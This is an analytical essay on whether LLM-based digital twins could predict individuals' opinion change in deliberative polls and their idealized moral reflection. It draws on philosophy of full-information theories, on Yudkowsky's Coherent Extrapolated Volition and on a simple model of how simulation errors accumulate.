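No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have simulated real participants in a discussion and compared each person's predicted change with their own answers before and after it. Pohl and colleagues followed the same people, but those people read comments alone. Jang and colleagues simulated a real deliberative poll, but scored the predictions for the group, not for each person.

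The test still to be done would use a new deliberative poll, because models' training data may include the results of earlier ones. Researchers would build a digital twin of each participant from an interview and the first questionnaire. Before the deliberation weekend, they would give each twin only the briefing material and register its prediction of the person's final answers. Afterwards, they could make a second set of predictions from recordings of each person's group, leaving out that person's own contributions so that the twin couldn't copy the answers. They would compare the predictions with two baselines, one assuming that nobody changes and the other that everyone moves towards the centre.

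Researchers could use the control group to estimate how much of the apparent change is noise. Suppose the changes in ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points among participants and 2.4 in the control group. If the noise is the same in both groups and unrelated to the effect of the weekend, the weekend accounts for 1 − 2.4² / 3², or 36%, of the variance in participants' changes. Even a perfect prediction of its effect on each person would then correlate only 0.6 with the observed changes. With 500 participants, a correlation as low as 0.15 would be distinguishable from chance.

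Researchers should also test the twins on the control group. People who give an extreme answer by accident tend to give a milder one next time, and a twin could score well by predicting this shift without predicting the effects of deliberation. If participants are randomly assigned to small groups, researchers can also check whether people with the same starting opinions end up with different views depending on their group. If they do, part of each person's final view depends on whom they happened to meet, and no twin built beforehand could predict that part.

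## Whether fading accuracy defeats simulated moral reflection

Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew more and thought more clearly, so the views she would reach after twenty years of deliberation would have special authority. A digital twin that could predict her views after a weekend of deliberation might also be able to predict these, since it can read and argue for thousands of simulated hours. But its accuracy may fade long before it reaches the end, and how much that matters depends on what the philosophers' theories require.

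### What a better-informed self would want

People often want things that would be bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. This suggests that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were fully informed.

In a LessWrong forum post updated in 2013, crazy88 and a co-author point out a flaw in that version. A man who wants to see a film should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of him would already know the time, so he wouldn't want to look it up.

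Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. A person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith similarly holds that a person has most reason to do what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of himself would do, or would advise him to do. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this adviser the "Ideal Advisor" and argues against such theories.

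Full-information theories are appealing partly because they tie a person's good to something in herself, according to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995). If her good had no connection with what moves her, it would be hard to explain why she should take an interest in it.

### Whether anyone could be the adviser

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. The post by crazy88 divides his case into four objections. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, and her informed self's outlook would too. Her informed selves at 40 and 60 may disagree, and the theory provides no rule for choosing between them.

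Sobel also holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Years in a convent, for example, would affect a nun's view of life as a soldier. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly remembers a life can judge it as the person living it would, and he suspects that the process might drive the adviser insane. His last objection is that an adviser with so much more knowledge and experience might conclude that the actual person's life is so limited that she would be better off dead.

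Rosati partly doubts that the adviser's wishes have authority over the person advised. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. But if the woman has none, an empathetic adviser's wishes may not move her, just as someone who hates chocolate wouldn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craved it. Rosati also argues that the idea of such an adviser is incoherent. To appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one from the inside, the adviser would have to be so changeable that he had no settled character from which to prefer either.

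Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He also thinks an adviser who knows everything the woman is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know, might escape Rosati's objections. In the 1997 thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers the point about authority by treating the ideals a person holds for herself as part of what motivates her.

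Another reply is that the critics set too high a standard. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument by the LessWrong contributor gwern, traces most of it to the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. No way of making moral decisions would meet that standard. If the adviser is allowed to err sometimes, he can have incomplete information and occasionally disagree with himself.

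Sobel's objections still matter for a simulation. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks the limitations these theories remove fundamentally shape how people value things. A woman's loyalty to her home town may depend on her never having lived anywhere else. If so, each improvement to her simulated self would remove some of what made its judgements hers, even if the simulation were perfectly accurate.

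### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

The best-known proposal for using a machine to work out such conclusions is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes that an AI far more intelligent than people should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", but only where different people's wishes, extrapolated in this way, agree strongly enough.

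In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Working out Fred's volition takes one fact that he lacks, but other cases would require years of education and argument, so Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted.

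- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.
- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee, his volition about bananas has spread.
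- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would refuse a banana on being given one and complain on not getting one.

This "distance" is different from the distance between a question and the data about a person. A simulation could easily predict a conclusion that someone would find shocking, yet be unable to predict which of two familiar jobs he would accept.

Yudkowsky wanted distance, spread and muddle to weaken warnings against doing something much more slowly than instructions to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-off future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not urging everyone to fill their lives with them. If the uncertainty became too great, the AI was to leave the question open or shut down safely instead of guessing.

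He set a tighter limit for people helping each other. Someone helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such extrapolation and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good.

Yudkowsky presented all this as provisional and said he might abandon the idea within a year. His wiki page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, still recommends it, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal.

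The proposal also assumes far better information than any digital twin has. The AI in the 2004 essay might work from a complete readout of someone's brain, while today's twins work from interviews and questionnaires. Their failures are therefore evidence against using current twins in this way, but much weaker evidence against the idea itself.

The post by crazy88 gives the version for one individual a more modest role than Railton's theory. Railton defines a person's good, so his account has to be right in every case. An extrapolation only has to estimate her values well enough to be useful. The post suggests simulating many versions of her, starting from different ages and following different paths, and letting them vote and trade like members of a parliament. This could combine the voices that Sobel found discordant without requiring any member to live several lives and forget them, but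 no member would have enough experience to compare every life. If most of the simulated paths led to insanity, most members chosen at random would be insane, and the post calls the result "a vote by the mad".

### Doubts about idealized values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has long been attracted to the view that a person should value whatever an idealized version of her would value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he explains why he no longer thinks this view can supply an authoritative standard. His main difficulty is that nothing seems to determine which idealization is right.

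Engineers could make a machine with its goal written into its code cleverer and better informed without changing the goal. But a person's beliefs, desires and habits of thought are too interconnected for anyone to hold her values fixed while improving everything else. On this view, her values are whatever the reflection procedure produces, and different procedures produce different values.

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to him might call it brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. The values of his ideal self depend on whether that self reads the novel, and the facts do not settle whether it should.

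The order of experiences may matter too. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values from someone who does these in the opposite order, even though both have the same information by the end. A procedure thorough enough to give a person full information may also make them unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light on tiny mirrors and cannot explain why to his ordinary self.

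Letting the person choose the procedure does not solve this. Her present preferences about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken, and her idealized preferences depend on the procedure she is trying to choose. Her approval afterwards is a poor test because almost any procedure could win it. For example, a process that turned her into a fanatic would probably also make her grateful for it.

### The argument from fading accuracy

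Even if someone settled on a procedure, a simulation would still have to follow it accurately.

1. A simulation becomes less accurate as the target moves away from what is known about the person.
2. Reflective conclusions are distant in subject, time and circumstances.
3. Nobody can check a simulated reflective conclusion against the real one.
4. So a simulated conclusion is weak evidence of what the person would conclude.

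The first premise is false as a general law. Kim and Lee's model, for example, predicted answers well across gaps of several years but poorly for unasked questions. A narrower premise is that accuracy falls when the model has no other people's answers to learn from and the person's known answers reveal little about the answer being predicted. This premise is enough for the argument if reflective conclusions meet both conditions.

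They clearly meet the first, as nobody has collected the views of a large group after twenty years of guided study. Not all of them meet the second, because some reflection just corrects a factual mistake. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring about this if he learned that the puppy was a simple robot without consciousness. A model that knows what Alfred cares about and what the puppy is can predict this without simulating decades of thought.

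Reflection may also change people's views less than the argument assumes. If most adults have settled dispositions, as Kiley and Vaisey's panel data suggest, a woman's considered view of abortion may be close to the one she holds now. A simulation could then predict her considered view well, but so could her present answer. The second premise is strongest for conclusions that would surprise the person herself, which are the ones people most want a simulation to find.

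The third premise holds for the end of the process but not for its beginning. Researchers can check what someone thinks after an hour of reading or a weekend of discussion, and they could follow the same people for several years. Accurate predictions over those periods would be some reassurance about longer ones. Inaccurate predictions would be more informative, because there is little reason to trust a model to predict the effect of three hundred books if it cannot predict the effect of three comments.

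Fading accuracy weakens the evidence from a simulation of a woman's moral reflection, but does not necessarily eliminate it. Suppose people like her would split evenly on a moral question after reflection, and her AI twin's prediction is right 60% of the time. If the twin predicts that she would say yes, the probability that she would rises from 50% to 60%. The larger problem is that nobody knows the twin's true accuracy. If it could be anywhere from 50% to 75%, the prediction could be worthless or quite valuable, and further simulation would not show which.

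### How errors accumulate

Long reflection adds another difficulty, because each simulated step starts from the result of the step before. Suppose an opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and that a step consists of considering one argument and revising the opinion. Let *E*ₙ be the gap between the simulated opinion and the real one after *n* steps. Each step adds a new error *e* and multiplies the existing gap by *L*:

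*E*ₙ₊₁ = *L* · *E*ₙ + *e*

If the simulation starts with no error, the gap after *n* steps is

*E*ₙ = *e*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹) = *e*(1 − *L*ⁿ) / (1 − *L*)

The last form applies when *L* is not 1. When *L* is below 1, *L*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* increases, and the gap approaches *e*/(1 − *L*). When *L* is 1, the gap grows by *e* at every step, and when *L* is above 1, it grows by more at each step. The table uses *e* = 0.05.

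| Steps | *L* = 0.8 | *L* = 0.95 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 1.00 | none | none |

No prediction on this scale can be wrong by more than 1, so a figure of 2.9 means the simulated opinion carries no information about the real one. Even 0.25 is not reassuring, because guessing 0.5 for everyone would miss by 0.25 on average if people's real conclusions were spread evenly along the scale.

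These figures are for the worst case, in which every new error pushes in the same direction. Errors partly cancel if they are independent and equally likely to push either way. With a typical error of 0.05, the typical gap after 20 steps is then about 0.08 for an *L* of 0.8, 0.22 for an *L* of 1 and 0.73 for an *L* of 1.1. Simulations probably fall between the two cases, because a model's prior tends to pull in the same direction each time. In Jang and colleagues' simulated debates, rooms ended in about the same place wherever they began.

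An *e* of 0.05 may also be too low. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the models' average errors after three comments were 16% to 23% of the scale's range. With an *e* of 0.16 and an *L* of 0.8, the limit would be 0.8. Part of that error is noise in people's ratings, which would not carry over from one step to the next, so the real *e* is probably lower than the measured error.

The multiplier *L* measures how one step of the person's own reflection changes the gap between two starting opinions, whether these belong to two people or are slightly different starting points for the same person. *L* is below 1 if the step brings the opinions closer together and above 1 if it moves them further apart. Reflection that brings different views together also corrects a simulation that has started to stray.

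The Dallas deliberative poll gives a rough idea of the values *L* can take. Over the weekend, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on refugee numbers shrank from 3.75 points to 2.33, a ratio of 0.62. On the Green New Deal it grew from 4.60 to 4.98, a ratio of 1.08. These ratios compare party averages, which can move closer while individuals drift apart, and most of the change had faded ten months later. Still, they suggest that *L* depends on the subject and can be above or below 1.

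Estimating *L* from simulations would be a mistake, because if every simulated person drifts towards the model's own opinion, simulated reflection will seem to converge strongly even where real people would still disagree.

The calculation greatly simplifies reflection by treating an opinion as one number and every step as alike, but real reflection can replace the question with a different one. For example, someone who starts by asking how much to give to charity may end up asking whether anyone has the right to own so much.

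### If reflection brings people together

One reply to the argument is that careful thinkers would end up in much the same place. The gap between two starting opinions is also multiplied by *L* at each step. If *L* is 0.8, two people who began at opposite ends of the scale would be only about 1% of its length apart after 20 steps. Errors about the person's starting opinion would then hardly matter.

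But then her interview and her 500 survey answers would also have almost no effect on the conclusion, and one simulation of a sensible person would serve for everybody. With an *L* of 1.1, an error of 0.05 in her starting opinion would instead grow to 0.34 in 20 steps, so the details about her would matter a great deal and no interview would be accurate enough.

A digital twin is useful only between these extremes. With an *L* of 0.95 and ten steps, about 60% of the original difference between two people remains, and independent mistakes of 0.05 per step produce a typical error of 0.13. A twin could then give information about the individual, but only if reflection takes fairly few steps and draws people together slowly on the subject in question.

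No one knows whether people would converge. Carlsmith thinks there might at least be partial agreement, since hardly any of his possible selves would want to fill the universe with helium. But a contributor to *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that coherence becomes harder the further one extrapolates, because people differ more in who they wish to be than in their everyday wishes. Convergence would not guarantee a good result. Carlsmith says a persuasive but corrupting idea might win over every version of a person who tries to learn everything.

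### Simulating how someone reasons

Perhaps simulations should reproduce how a person reasons, rather than extrapolate from her answers as those tested so far do. Her answers belong to particular questions, but her way of weighing evidence, her respect for rules and her suspicion of experts might apply to questions nobody has yet asked. A simulation of her reasoning could then stay accurate on a wider range of new questions.

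In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky describes an AI that would build an accurate model of how someone makes decisions, separate their ultimate values from their beliefs, and replace those beliefs with more accurate ones. Rerunning the decision would show that the man with the bleach wants water. Yudkowsky adds that a real model of human decisions would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it would take more than adding knowledge and running it forward.

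Most conditioning data are poor evidence of how a person reasons, because surveys record people's conclusions and seldom how they reached them. Current models also reason differently from people. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies were too rational, and those in Pohl and colleagues' experiment failed to respond to the comments that changed real people's minds. Whoever builds the simulation would also have to decide which of a person's habits to keep. If someone cares more about one child in a photograph than about a thousand children counted in a table, that could be a bias for reflection to remove or part of what she values. This choice again raises Carlsmith's question about procedures.

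Research on simulating a particular person's moral reflection seems to be scarce. Recent experiments, such as *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), have looked at the models' own judgements, with no description of a person to simulate. In that study, groups of models discussed a moral scenario and tried to reach a consensus, and each model then wrote a private argument and rated the decision from 1 to 7. In another condition, the models reflected alone. As the title indicates, the groups leaned further towards utilitarian judgements than the models reflecting alone. If simulated people shift in the same way, their conclusions will depend partly on whether the designer had them reflect alone or in a group.

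Researchers could test the idea without waiting for anyone to finish reflecting. They could record a person explaining her decisions in ten moral dilemmas, then have a twin use those explanations to predict which considerations she would raise in an eleventh and which change to the facts would reverse her decision. They would need to compare it with a twin that had seen only her ten verdicts. If the explanations helped more as the dilemmas became less familiar, that would be evidence that a person's reasoning generalizes better than her verdicts.

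### Letting the person check each step

The person could also correct the simulation as it goes. If she removes a share *c* of the gap between the simulated opinion and her own after each step, the multiplier falls from *L* to *L*(1 − *c*), and the new error falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With an *L* of 1.1 and an *e* of 0.05, removing half of the gap each time keeps the total error below 0.06 however long the process runs. Removing only a tenth would leave a multiplier of 0.99 and a limit of 4.5, which is too large for the simulation to be useful. Frequent and fairly accurate checking could therefore make even a simulation of divergent reflection usable.

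But to check each step, she has to know what she would think. If she first considers the argument and forms her own view, the check is independent, but she has done the reflecting herself, which is practical for 20 steps but not for 20 years of reflection. If she instead reads the simulated conclusion with its reasons and says whether she agrees, the check is quick, but the simulation may have persuaded her. Like the reader of the egoist novel, she might approve of a change she would have rejected if she had come to it another way.

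She can also check only what she understands. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues for a similar limit on Railton's theory, in which what a fully informed self could reliably convey to her limits what it could reasonably want her to want. A simulation she checks therefore stays within Yudkowsky's short distance, or medium distance if she is patient.

Her refusal would not show that a conclusion was wrong, either. Yudkowsky considered asking a "Last Judge" to review the extrapolation's result and give a single yes or no before the AI acted. He then imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the country in 2000, and thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. A veto protects people from a simulation that has gone wrong, but it can also block the moral progress that reflection is supposed to bring.

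### If there is no fact to match

A simulation can be accurate only if there is a fact about what she would conclude, and perhaps there isn't one. If her conclusion would depend on the order of her reading or on the teacher she happened to have, as the students' views on meat seem to have done, then "what she would conclude" does not pick out a single opinion, and the simulation's answer is neither right nor wrong.

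A simulation could instead try to show the range of conclusions she might reach. One reader of *Against utilitarianism* suggests that if some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may not be comparable for her. A hundred simulated reflections, each with different books in a different order, might show which conclusions nearly always appear and which depend on chance. Current twins vary too little for this, so agreement among a hundred simulations could easily reflect one shared prior.

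David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, raises a more basic difficulty. Making sure that a watch has a good battery is sensible because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be just as correct as any other. Likewise, if a person's attitudes create what is valuable for her, it is unclear why her improved attitudes should count for more than the ones she has. Carlsmith concludes that she may treat her hypothetical selves as advisers, but has to decide for herself how much authority to give them.

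### Compared with the alternatives

People have to make moral decisions before they finish reflecting, and their other guides, such as their own forecasts or a relative's judgement, are also unreliable. To be useful, a simulated conclusion has to be more accurate than the opinion the person already holds, whose error is the amount by which reflection would change it. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simulation with an error of 0.25 does worse than her present opinion if reflection would move her by 0.1, but better if it would move her by 0.4. Simulation therefore offers most where reflection would change her opinion most, but its errors are also likely to be largest in those cases.

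Yudkowsky's rule that uncertainty should weaken warnings less than instructions suits a simulation of unknown accuracy. If a simulation predicts that a person would come to regret an irreversible decision, she loses little by waiting a month. But if it predicts that she would come to approve of giving away her savings, that is a poor reason to give them away.

Simulated moral reflection also produces arguments, and their quality does not depend on how closely the simulation resembles the person. If the simulation concludes that she should stop eating meat and gives a reason she had not considered, she can judge that reason herself. The simulation's accuracy matters only when she finds the reason unconvincing and the simulation predicts that she would accept it after another ten years of thought.
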